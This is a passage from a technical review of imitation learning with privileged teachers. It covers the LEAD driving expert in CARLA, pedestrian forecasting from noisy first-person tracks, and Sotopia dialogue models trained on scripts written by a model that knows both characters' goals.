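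The map did not help by itself. A student that copied the autopilot directly completed 20% of the test routes, and one that copied the map-reading network on the same recordings completed 16%. The gains came from using the network to produce labels that the recordings didn't contain. When the student drove and the network labelled each situation it reached, as in DAgger, success rose to 64%. When the network instead labelled every recorded situation with a path for each of the four possible commands, success rose to 96%. With both methods, it reached 100%.

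Chen and colleagues also tried training one network to draw the map from the camera picture and another to drive from the drawn map. The first network drew good maps from recorded data but wrong ones from slightly unfamiliar pictures, and the driving network failed. Even with extra training data to correct this, success stayed at about 60%.

On NoCrash, a harder benchmark, the student did about as well as its privileged teacher when the weather was familiar. It completed 94% of routes in regular traffic and 51% in dense traffic, compared with 95% and 46% for the teacher. In new weather, the student's completion rates fell to 62% and 39%, while the teacher's hardly changed. The student also failed 30% of the new-weather routes that had no traffic, which means much of its trouble was with seeing the road. NoCrash varies the amount of traffic but not how much of it is hidden, so these results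 are weak evidence about hidden road users.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a van blocks the view of the pavement, and a pedestrian has a 0.1 probability of stepping out from behind it. Only the expert can see whether anyone is there. Driving on earns a reward of 1 if nobody steps out and −20 if somebody does. Stopping earns 0, and creeping forward slowly enough to stop in time earns 0.5.

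| Driver | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Drives on if the road is clear, otherwise stops | 0.9 |
| Student that copies the expert's average | Drives on 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time | −0.99 |
| Student that copies the expert's commonest action | Always drives on | −1.1 |
| Cautious driver | Always creeps | 0.5 |

When the student can't see behind the van, driving on has an average reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, yet the averaging student drives on 90% of the time. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, driving on has an average reward of 1 − 21p, which is better than creeping only when p is below about 2.4%. The expert always knows whether a pedestrian is there, so it never creeps, and its recordings contain no examples of creeping, the best action for the student.

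The loss determines which mistake the student makes. Chen and colleagues minimised the absolute difference between the student's points and the teacher's. The best guess under that loss is the median, so a perfectly trained student would drive past the van at full speed. DAgger wouldn't change this, because the expert would still label nine situations in ten "drive on".

The recordings can also make the student falsely certain, like the robots at the two stations. The expert stops whenever a pedestrian is behind the van, so in its recordings a car that passes the van at full speed never meets one. The student's input includes its own speed, so once it has picked up speed, it could treat that as evidence that nobody is behind the van, although the probability of a pedestrian is still 0.1. DAgger does remove this error, as it did for the robots.

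### Experts that became too good

Nguyen (2025), in *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation*, describes how Jaeger gave CARLA's rule-based expert privileged access to other agents' exact positions, velocities and future intentions. Both the expert and the students that copied it drove better. Zimmerlin later found that experts slowed down for pedestrians whom the student's sensors could barely detect, so students learned to slow down without learning what to slow down for. Restricting the expert to observable cues improved the students' driving.

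The expert in most of the following comparisons is PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules. It plans a route, adjusts it to pass stationary obstacles, and then chooses a speed by predicting whether its path will cross another road user's. The prediction uses every road user's exact position and motion.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, December 2025) distinguishes two ways in which such an expert knows too much. Visibility asymmetry means the expert reacts to things outside the student's sensor coverage, such as the pedestrian behind the van. Uncertainty asymmetry means the expert has exact values for things the student can only estimate, such as an oncoming car's speed. With exact values, the expert can pass safely through a small gap, but a student that copies the manoeuvre has to judge the gap from its sensors, and a small error can cause a crash.

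Their new expert, also called LEAD, keeps PDM-Lite's way of planning a route but changes how it chooses its speed:

- It ignores road users outside the camera's view or hidden from it, and traffic lights that the camera can't see.
- It stops as soon as enough of a moving pedestrian is visible, where PDM-Lite waited until it predicted a collision.
- It drives more slowly in rain, fog and darkness, at junctions with a blocked view, and between rows of parked cars.
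- When it turns across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles in its collision checks, so that it relies less on their exact speed.

The reductions in speed are small. *Supplementary Material for LEAD*, by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, gives their maximum total as 1.75 metres per second, so on a street with a 30 km/h limit the expert still reaches at least 23.7 km/h.

The van example shows why the expert needs slower speeds as well as a restricted view. An expert that only ignored hidden pedestrians would drive past the van every time and average −1.1, so the student would easily learn to copy the wrong actions. An expert that also slows down where the view is blocked provides the missing examples of creeping. LEAD slows its expert by a fixed rule based on how much the camera can see, without estimating how likely it is that someone is there.

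According to the project page for *LEAD*, an expert with restricted information sometimes misjudges a gap in traffic, as a student would, and has to recover. This is useful because its recordings then include recoveries that a better-informed expert would never have needed. The page also shows a student taught by PDM-Lite braking too late and hitting a pedestrian in clear conditions. A student trained on LEAD's recordings brakes early and waits. The pedestrian was visible in both cases, so the first student's problem was the small safety margin it had copied from PDM-Lite.

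### A test with the same student

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of the new expert by training the same student, TransFuser v5, on equal amounts of data from each expert. TransFuser v5 combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers trained three models per expert and compared them on two benchmarks.

Both benchmarks use a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

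| Average driving score | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student taught by PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Student taught by LEAD | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The student's score rose by half on Longest6 v2, although its new teacher scored no better than the old one. The gain on Bench2Drive was only 1.4 points.

Much of this difference may come from the length of the routes. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that each contains exactly one dangerous situation. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, and *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts between 5 and 21 such situations on each. *BLUE* (2026) points out that multiplied penalties lower scores more on long routes because more infractions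 can accumulate.

Suppose a car finishes every route but hits a vehicle in 10% of dangerous situations. Its average score is 96 on routes with one such situation and 54 on routes with 15. Halving its collision rate raises these averages to 98 and 74, a gain of 2 points on the short routes and 20 on the long ones.

The LEAD and PDM-Lite experts have equal driving scores, but LEAD drives somewhat differently and is not just PDM-Lite with a restricted view. LEAD completed 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite. On Longest6 v2, LEAD covered 93% of the distance and PDM-Lite covered all of it, so LEAD must have lost less of its score to infractions.

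### What the test leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the two asymmetries separately. The supplement lists every change to the expert's information as a single step called "Align State", so the 11.5-point gain can't be split between the changes involving hidden road users and those involving exact speeds. The categories also overlap, since the main paper treats slower driving in bad weather as a remedy for uncertainty asymmetry and the supplement lists it under visibility.

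Some of the gain may also come from caution that has little to do with what the student can see. According to the supplement, LEAD keeps at least 6 metres from bicycles where PDM-Lite kept 1, and its top speed in urban junctions is 7 metres per second instead of nearly 18. A student with slow reactions or poor steering would benefit from copying these habits even if it could see everything. One could separate the effects by training some students on an expert with full information and LEAD's cautious settings, and others on an expert with restricted information and PDM-Lite's settings.

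LEAD's headline results are much higher than those in the controlled test because Nguyen and colleagues then improved the student too. The table shows the results as each change is added.

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, taught by PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Expert's information and driving adjusted | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Better use of information about the car's own route | 42.13 | 89.29 |
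| Radar | 42.60 | 90.01 |
| Larger and more varied dataset, smaller network | 50.01 | 94.01 |
| Tuned steering | 57.74 | 94.72 |
| Final version, TransFuser v6, with the larger network | 62.92 | 95.28 |

The new expert accounts for about 29% of the total gain on Longest6 v2 and 12% on Bench2Drive. The third row concerns the route of the student's own car. The expert had a detailed route, but the student received only the next point to head for and sometimes steered straight at it through traffic. Nguyen and colleagues removed the component that caused much of this and gave the student the previous and following points too. These changes give the student no information about what other drivers see or intend, but a student that no longer steers straight at its next point can respond better to the traffic it does see.

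LEAD also used its simulated scenes to improve models that plan paths from real camera recordings. The gains were small but consistent across three benchmarks. But those models learned only from labels of what was in the scenes, not from the expert's driving, so the results aren't evidence that the restricted expert would be a better teacher on real roads.

### Copying more when the student is unsure

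Instead of changing the expert, developers can change how closely the student copies it. Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, tested this with Belief-Aware Guided Soft Actor-Critic. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from a privileged teacher:

penalty = λ · ‖π(h) − D(h)‖²

Here π(h) is the student's action, and D(h) is a network's prediction of the teacher's action from the student's history h. Since D lacks the hidden information, its prediction tends towards the average of what the teacher would do. The weight λ sets how strongly the student is pulled towards that average.

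The method raises λ when the student seems unsure and lowers it when the student seems confident. It measures uncertainty by how much five networks disagree when predicting the student's next observation. Raising λ makes sense if the student is unsure only because it is inexperienced. But if it is unsure because a car is hidden, the teacher's action may depend on that car, and copying the teacher is then least useful. ADVISOR, described earlier, reduces copying in such cases.

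Haklidir tested the method in a simple motorway simulation. At each step, each nearby vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing from the student's input in the mild setting, 25% in the moderate one and 50% in the severe one. Sensor noise also increased from mild to severe. The table gives average returns.

| Weight on copying the teacher | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
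| Constant, 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
| Constant, 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
| Adapted to uncertainty | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.01 | – | – | 116.5 |

In the mild setting, the adaptive method did barely better than having no teacher. Its lead in the moderate setting comes from a single training run. In the severe setting, with three runs per method, it did worse on average than either constant weight, though its results varied less from run to run. A weight that fell over time, regardless of uncertainty, did best.

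The adaptive weight fell close to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps and almost stopped adapting, even when half the vehicles were missing at any moment. Haklidir calls the cause "observability blindness". A hidden vehicle appears as zeros both in the data the five networks receive and in the data they have to predict, so their predictions can agree without containing any information about where the vehicle is. A longer initial period of strong guidance didn't help either, apparently because the student came to depend on the guidance and became unstable when it ended.

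Haklidir proposes training the five networks to predict the full state, including hidden vehicles, but hasn't tested this. It may not be enough, because with squared error and enough data, all five networks would predict the same average position for a hidden car, as LIAM's decoder does for an unseen partner, and their disagreement would again disappear. A network that predicted the spread of possible positions would better measure what the student can't see.

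Steadily reducing the weight on copying the teacher has a plausible advantage in the van example. Early copying teaches the student to drive, and rewards can later teach it to creep, which the teacher never demonstrates. Suphx, the mahjong program, removed its hidden tiles on a similar schedule. But the ranking of the methods is uncertain, because the adaptive method averaged 98.8 in one severe run and 134.0 in another with the same settings and random seed. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst guided methods. The vehicles also disappeared independently at each step, so a missing car would often be back at the next step, which is more like a faulty sensor than a van that hides a pedestrian until it is too late.

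### Standings since LEAD

*History of the TransFuser Family* (2025), written by LEAD's developers, called TransFuser v6 the best model on all benchmarks for the current generation of CARLA as of December 2025. TransFuser v6 scores about 95 on Bench2Drive and about 62 on Longest6 v2. Several later papers leave it out of their comparisons and so report lower scores as the state of the art. On Bench2Drive, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* reported 86.97 in March 2026, and *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported 77.90 in June. In July, Shi and colleagues reported 86.8 on Bench2Drive and 39.89 on Longest6 v2.

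These models use different sensors, and Shi and colleagues rely on a single camera. A version of TransFuser v6 that used only cameras, facing all directions, still scored 91.6 and 43. In *CLEAR*, a student that had first copied an expert then practised with reinforcement learning in 64 simulators at once, and its score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18.43 to 39.89. A student that experiences the consequences of its own driving can learn to be careful where its expert had no need to be. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from this added care, because practice also teaches a car to recover from its own steering errors.

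High scores on Bench2Drive also warrant some caution, because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's own controller steers towards the next point on the route, overriding the model being tested.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests whether learned drivers can handle altered versions of familiar situations, such as pedestrians walking along the road instead of crossing it. It combines the driving score with the share of routes completed without an infraction. Across seven learned drivers, this combined score was 16.3% lower on average on the altered versions. Nguyen and colleagues found that TransFuser v6 did better than all seven, but its score still fell by 18.4%, from 91.7 to 74.8. When pedestrians were walking in its lane, its score fell from 93.2 to 50.5.

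Better sensors probably wouldn't solve this. PlanT 2.0, a learned driver that receives the simulator's exact data even after training, lost 25%, more than TransFuser v6. A version of PDM-Lite, whose rules check for collisions whatever the pedestrian is doing, lost less than 2%. PlanT 2.0 had accurate data on where everyone was, but its training had covered only some of the ways other road users behave.

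## Pedestrian forecasts trained on overhead tracks

Pedestrian forecasters often learn from complete data and then have to work without it, whereas PlanT 2.0 keeps its exact data after training. A forecaster takes the recent paths of the people in a scene and predicts where each will walk next, which helps a robot plan its way through a crowd. It learns without a teacher or a reward because its training recordings show where everyone went. Those recordings, which usually come from an overhead camera, contain the privileged information.

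ETH/UCY is one of the most common benchmarks. It contains 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, according to Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. The model receives everyone's positions at eight time steps, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Researchers usually train it on four scenes and test it on the fifth. If yₜ is a person's true position at step t and ŷₜ the predicted one, the two standard error measures are

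average displacement error = (1/12) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

final displacement error = ‖ŷ₁₂ − y₁₂‖

A forecast that drifts off course by another 10 centimetres at each step has an average error of 0.65 metres and a final error of 1.2 metres. Many models produce 20 forecasts per person, and the benchmark counts only the best one. This scoring is generous, because a robot can't tell in advance which of the 20 will be most accurate.

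### What a robot sees from the ground

A robot's camera films people from among them, so their tracks have gaps where they walk behind one another or out of the picture. When two people cross, the tracking software may swap their identities and attach each person's earlier track to the other. Positions are also noisy because the software has to estimate them from a flat image. Nishimura, Nobuhara and Nishino (2022), in *ViewBirdiformer*, add that the video combines people's movements with the camera's own, and that a dense crowd hides the fixed background that could help separate them.

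Better tracking software hasn't removed these errors. *HiMAP* (2026), a paper on forecasting for driving, notes that most published trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently they keep each agent's identity. Nearly all forecasting methods still assume that tracking is reliable.

### A swerve around someone out of view

Forecasters often use the people nearby to explain a person's path, so a missing neighbour can change what that path seems to mean. Suppose 80% of sudden sidesteps are to avoid someone, after which the walker returns to the original line, and 20% are the start of a turn towards a new destination. An overhead recording always shows the person the walker avoided. A model trained on such recordings learns that a sidestep with nobody nearby is always a turn. Now suppose a robot can't see half of the people whom others step aside for. By Bayes' rule,

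P(turn | sidestep, nobody visible) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The model predicts a turn with certainty, but two out of three of these walkers will return to their original line. It processes a scene with a person missing from its input as if no one were there, so it predicts a change of destination when the walker is only making a brief detour. A driving expert that brakes for a hidden pedestrian leaves a similar unexplained action in its recordings. If the forecaster were retrained on what the robot sees, it would learn the correct probability of a turn, one third, though it still couldn't distinguish the walkers who were turning from those who weren't.

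But this mechanism may have little effect on average errors. Makansi and colleagues removed all of each person's neighbours from the input to trained forecasters. On ETH/UCY, the average error of one model, Trajectron++, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 metres. On recordings of basketball games, where players constantly react to each other, its average error rose by 36% and its final error by 69%. The models had evidently learned very little about interactions from ETH/UCY, so hidden neighbours could hardly distort their forecasts. However, rare, serious mistakes may barely change an average. If one walker in a hundred sidesteps someone and that walker's forecast is off by an extra metre, the average error rises by only one centimetre.

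### Bad inputs and clean-only training

A forecaster's error can rise on a robot for two reasons. The robot's inputs contain less information, which would hurt any forecaster, and a model trained only on clean tracks doesn't know how to handle them. To separate these, let E(A, B) be the error of a model trained on inputs A and tested on inputs B:

cost of bad inputs = E(robot, robot) − E(clean, clean)

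cost of clean-only training = E(clean, robot) − E(robot, robot)

When a model trained only on clean overhead tracks is used on a robot, the increase in its error has two parts. Retraining can remove only the part caused by training on clean tracks alone. Measuring both parts requires three tests on the same people.

### T2FPV: the same streets at eye level

*T2FPV* (Stoler, Jana and colleagues, 2022) made a first-person version of ETH/UCY. Simulated pedestrians walked the recorded paths through detailed 3D models of the original locations. Each carried a virtual camera 1.6 metres above the ground, facing the direction of travel. Detection and tracking software then processed the video from every camera. Between 28% and 51% of the past positions were missing, depending on the location, and straight-line interpolation filled the gaps in the tracks.

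A recurrent forecaster called VRNN had an average error of 0.44 metres and a final error of 0.89 metres with overhead tracks. With first-person inputs, these errors rose to 1.51 and 2.08 metres. Stoler and colleagues trained their models on the first-person inputs, so the rise is an estimate of how much bad inputs increase error, not of the effect of training only on clean tracks.

The estimate is rough because the overhead figures come from earlier publications and the first-person version counts a pedestrian once for every camera that recorded them. The software also had to match each first-person track to an overhead one, and when it matched a track to the wrong person, even a perfect forecast would have counted as an error.

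Stoler and colleagues added a network called CoFE (Correction of FPV Errors, where FPV means first-person view) to correct the forecaster's inputs. CoFE takes a track whose gaps have been filled in and is trained to reproduce the true overhead track. Like LIAM's encoder, it receives only information the agent has at deployment but learns from a privileged target. The forecaster then uses CoFE's output for the missing points and the tracker's positions for the rest.

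Across three forecasters and three ways of filling gaps, CoFE lowered errors by 11.73% on average. VRNN's average error fell from 1.51 to 1.31 metres, reversing about a fifth of the increase. CoFE worked best when trained jointly with the forecaster. For the SGNet forecaster, joint training lowered the average error from 1.00 to 0.82 metres, while separate training lowered it only to 0.98.

### EgoTraj-Bench: a real robot's camera

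*EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated cameras with a real one. It used the TBD dataset, in which overhead cameras and a moving robot filmed the same people indoors at the same time. Standard software tracked people in the robot's video and converted their positions to metres on the floor. Liu and colleagues paired each noisy track with the overhead track that best matched its position, speed and acceleration. In each of the 36,947 pairs, the model's input is the noisy past, and its training targets are the clean past and future. About 37% of the input positions are missing.

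The tests covered five existing forecasters and a new one, BiFlow, which has one encoder and two decoders. One decoder learns to reconstruct the clean past and the other to predict the future, so the shared encoder has to learn features that help with both. Only the future decoder runs after training.

The table gives the average error in metres for the best of 20 forecasts. The last column contains corrected results for a newer version of the dataset. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report these results in *ObsBridge*, alongside their own retraining of BiFlow.

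| Model | Simulated first-person ETH/UCY | Real robot, earlier results | Real robot, corrected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRNN | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AC-VRNN | 1.49 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| SGNet | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| TUTR | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| MoFlow | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| BiFlow | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

It is hard to say how much each model degraded, because most of these errors have no matching figure for clean tracks. Liu and colleagues compare MoFlow's error of 0.67 metres in the simulated scenes with about 0.20 metres on clean tracks, but they give no such comparison for the real recordings.

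At least three of the existing models, VRNN, AC-VRNN and SGNet, still had high errors in simulated scenes after training on first-person inputs. Liu and colleagues describe the existing models as trained on overhead views, which suggests that training only on clean data caused the errors. However, their simulated-scene results for these three are the same ones that Stoler and colleagues had published for models trained on first-person inputs.

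BiFlow's advantage over MoFlow, the best existing model, has also shrunk. In the earlier results it was about 10% in both settings. In the corrected results for the real robot, BiFlow's average error is only one centimetre lower than MoFlow's, and its final error, 0.46 metres, is one centimetre higher. When Wang and colleagues retrained BiFlow, its error in the simulated scenes was 0.64 metres instead of 0.60.

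CoFE didn't help MoFlow in the simulated scenes, where the average error rose slightly to 0.69 metres. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CoFE correcting only the missing points. That may be true for MoFlow, but Stoler and colleagues found that SGNet's error was lower when CoFE replaced only the missing points (0.82 metres) than when it replaced every point (0.94 metres).

### Most of the score comes from the robot's own path

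The benchmark's average includes forecasts of the robot's own path, whose history is clean because the robot measures its own movement. In Wang and colleagues' test, 6,908 of the 9,828 paths belonged to the robot, and 78% of the scenes had no usable pedestrian track. BiFlow's error was 0.31 metres overall, 0.20 for the robot and 0.57 for pedestrians. The forecast that BiFlow ranked first was off by 0.98 metres on average, about three times the error of the best of its 20 forecasts.

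BiFlow's error was 0.34 metres for pedestrians visible to the camera at all eight steps and 0.69 metres for those visible at three or fewer. The same trained model produced both results, so this is fairly good evidence of how much missing observations increase the error. Crowding may explain some of the difference, since people who are often out of view may also walk in denser crowds, where their paths are harder to predict.

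Wang and colleagues' own model, ObsBridge, estimates each person's true past and gives the estimate to the forecaster. Training starts with clean histories and gradually replaces them with estimated ones, much as Suphx's training gradually removed the hidden tiles from its input. This schedule didn't improve the top-ranked forecast, whose average error was 0.94 metres without it and 0.97 with it. Letting the model combine information across people reduced the error to 0.92. The error fell to 0.87 when the model also received data on which positions the camera had recorded and how far the estimate had moved them. With this data, the forecaster can treat two estimated paths that look the same differently when one is based on eight sightings and the other on three.

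### The same models, retrained

Neither T2FPV nor EgoTraj-Bench compares a model trained on clean data with the same model retrained on first-person inputs. The closest test, in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), uses fixed surveillance cameras. It compares five set-ups for each of three forecasters, all on the output of real tracking software.

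The table gives their results for a video of a street in Oxford. The first number is the average error, in metres, of the best of 20 forecasts. Each forecast also came with a region that should contain the person's true position 95% of the time, and the second number is how often it did.

| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57, 26% | 0.81, 83% | 0.91, 75% |
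| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter to smooth the test inputs | 0.69, 46% | 0.76, 75% | 0.76, 70% |
| Tracker output | 0.91, 73% | 0.68, 95% | 0.72, 86% |
| Clean tracks with simulated tracking errors | 0.64, 59% | 0.58, 97% | 0.60, 94% |
| Simulated errors and a clean-track teacher | 0.56, 86% | 0.51, 98% | 0.54, 95% |

Training on tracker output lowered the average error by 16% to 42% on this video and helped in all but one of the six comparisons on two other datasets. Training on simulated errors worked better, lowering the average error by 21% to 59% across all three datasets, perhaps because a model trained on one tracker's output can overfit to that tracker's mistakes. Since the test inputs were the same, at least that share of the clean-trained models' error came from their training.

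Clean-only training also made the models overconfident. VISTA's 95% regions contained the person only about a quarter of the time. Smoothing the inputs reduced the errors of all three models, but it made MART and SingularTrajectory even more overconfident.

The teacher in the last row forecasts from clean tracks, and the student learns to match the positions it predicts. Da Silva Martins and colleagues don't make the student copy the teacher's uncertainty, because the student forecasts from noisy tracks and should be less certain. On VIRAT, another surveillance dataset, students that copied only the positions had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52 metres. Students that also copied the uncertainty had errors of 0.52 to 0.58 metres, about the same as students without a teacher.

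These results cover noisy positions and uncertain identities in footage from fixed cameras, but not neighbours who are missing altogether. T2FPV's simulator recorded which pedestrians were visible to each camera, so researchers could delete only the hidden neighbours from otherwise clean overhead tracks. Comparing a model trained on the complete scenes with one retrained on the reduced scenes would show how often a swerve around an unseen person misleads a forecaster.

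### Forecasting from a car's own perception

Vehicle forecasting developed in a similar way. Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, pointed out that conventional methods had advanced on curated data, which assumes perfect maps, detection and tracking. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still called for a benchmark with realistic conditions.

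*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of noisy inputs from the effect of training only on clean data. It tests two vehicle forecasters, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, with errors in the estimated positions of other vehicles, including positions shared between vehicles by radio. After retraining on errors with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres, both models stayed close to their noise-free accuracy at those noise levels. This kind of noise therefore reduces accuracy only slightly in itself, and most of the loss in accuracy comes from training only on clean data.

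When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 metres, far more than in retraining, the retrained models' errors grew by a factor of less than about 1.5. With a Kalman filter instead of retraining, errors grew about threefold for DeMo++ and eightfold for Forecast-MAE.

Pedestrian forecasters may recover less, because a model can average out noise over several positions but has nothing to average when the camera never captured the person. Some forecasters avoid the separate problem of swapped identities by not using identities. *RealTraj* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2024) predicts pedestrians' paths directly from detections, and *HiMAP* reconstructs vehicles' past paths from detections without identity labels.

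## Language models that write both sides of a conversation

A language model that writes both sides of a dialogue has access to everything both speakers know. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns to speak from such dialogues. That model is like a student whose teacher sees everything, because many of the lines it learns from depend on facts that the speaker could not have known.

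### One writer or two speakers

The experiment used Sotopia, a test environment in which 40 characters with backgrounds and secrets meet in 90 social scenarios. Both characters know the setting, such as an antique chair for sale at $100, but each also has a private goal, such as buying the chair for $80. The conversations took place in three ways:

- In script mode, one model receives both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole dialogue in one go.
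- In agents mode, two models take turns, and each receives only its own character's goal and secrets.
- In mind-reader mode, two models take turns, but each can also read the other character's goal and secrets.

Zhou and colleagues ran 450 conversations per model in each mode, with five pairs of characters for every scenario. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how far the characters had achieved their goals.

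| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mind readers | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Knowing both characters' goals explains only part of why scripts scored higher. With Mixtral, mind readers, who also know both goals, scored nearly as well as scripts, but with GPT-3.5 they closed only a third of the gap. The rest probably comes from the script writer's control over what the other character says next. Mind readers did about as well as scripts when two strangers had to find a mutual friend. They did clearly worse when two characters bargained over a sale, where a mind reader can see the other side's target price but can't make the other side accept an offer.

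Papers don't always specify which mode their simulations used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents* (2023), a well-known simulation of social life, to find that an early version generated conversations much as script mode does.

### What the fine-tuned model copied

Human raters also found the scripts more natural than the agents' conversations, so scripts look like good training data. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write scripts for 269 new scenarios, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these scripts, one line at a time. For each line, the model received the setting, the speaker's goal and the conversation so far, but not the other character's goal. GPT-3.5 had been given both goals when it wrote the script.

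In agents mode, the fine-tuned model scored 7.93, about two thirds of the way from the ordinary agents' 6.95 to the scripts' 8.44. Most of this gain seems to have little to do with understanding the other character. In the bargaining task, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the ordinary agents' conversations, in which characters tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. After fine-tuning, 93% of the agents' conversations ended in a deal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned to be agreeable, not to negotiate. The deal rate alone can't show whether they are right, because it doesn't reflect the price. A buyer who immediately pays the full $100 for the chair raises the rate as much as one who argues the seller down to $80.

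The evidence from the mutual-friend task is stronger. Each stranger has a list of five friends, with their hobbies and employers, and one friend is on both lists. The instructions forbid simply listing the names. On average, the shared friend first came up 13% of the way through scripted conversations and 39% of the way through conversations between agents. In one script, a character remarks on the party and then asks whether the other knows Jacob, the friend they share. The model that wrote the script had both lists, so it didn't have to guess which friend to ask about.

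The fine-tuned model learned to ask the same kind of question early, but it has only one list. If nothing in the conversation favours any of the five friends, the averaging formula for students applies, and a perfect copy names each with probability one fifth, so it is wrong 80% of the time. In a published example, the model asks about Chris, learns that the other character doesn't know him, and tries Demetrius, who isn't on the other list either. The scripts offer little help at this point, because a writer who already knows the answer has no reason to include a wrong guess or a question that could narrow the list down, such as where the other person's friends work. The fine-tuned model barely improved on this task.

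In the scripts, characters agree to a deal almost regardless of what either side wants, so a student can copy this habit without any hidden information. But which friend to name depends entirely on the hidden list, so the student learns the form of the question without learning whom to name.

The scripts could also teach a false inference. When one character in a script asks about a friend by name, the other character nearly always knows that friend. A model trained on the scripts might therefore treat a question about Chris as evidence that its character knows Chris, and falsely claim to know him. A count of such claims would show whether this happens, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one.

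Human raters no longer showed a statistically significant preference for the scripts over the fine-tuned model's conversations (p = 0.07), though with only 30 ratings per comparison, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. But the model's turns had become much shorter, averaging 15 words. A developer who judged the model by how natural it sounded would probably have missed its failure to find mutual friends.

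The goal scores for these two tasks in the paper's appendix contradict both the text and the main chart, so the deal rates and the position of the friend's name are better evidence than the scores.

### Training through conversation

The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now old models, and an automatic judge scored their conversations. It tested only one training method, a single pass through scripts that GPT-3.5 had written itself. The results are good evidence of how omniscient dialogues can mislead a model trained on them, but they don't show how well current models handle hidden goals.

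In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the 90 Sotopia scenarios with GPT-4o and new characters. Before each reply, an agent describes what its partner seems to believe, want, intend and feel. It then writes several replies and chooses one for its empathy, strategy and consistency. These agents scored higher than script mode on key measures of dialogue quality, so a model given both characters' goals doesn't always write the better conversation. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several replies rather than from understanding the partner better.

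In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, through conversation. Qwen first learned to imitate conversations between GPT-4o agents. GPT-4o also read finished conversations and scored how much each line contributed to the speaker's goal, the relationship and finding things out. A reward model learned to predict these scores from the conversation up to that line. Qwen then practised against a copy of itself, with the reward model scoring its lines.

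The privileged information here is the rest of the conversation, which GPT-4o is given when it scores a line. On the hardest scenarios, the trained model's goal score was 7.81 when GPT-4o had this information and 6.69 when it scored each line without what followed, compared with 6.76 for copying alone.

This method uses the hidden information to score lines, whereas a script uses it to write them. The reward model can't distinguish between the speaker's possible partners, so it can at best predict a line's average score across them. In the mutual-friend task, the predicted score for a random guess would therefore reflect its one-in-five chance of being right. A useful question could score higher, partly because the method rewards gaining information separately.

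The judge's scores show a larger improvement than people found. The table shows average goal scores for three versions of the model on the hardest scenarios.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | Human raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL, with all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the rewards for relationships and finding things out raised the score GPT-4o gave by 0.60 but the score humans gave by only 0.09. Scores also depend on the partner and the judge. Across all the scenarios, Sotopia-RL scored 8.31 with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the published model with a small Qwen model as its partner and DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, and it scored 4.79.

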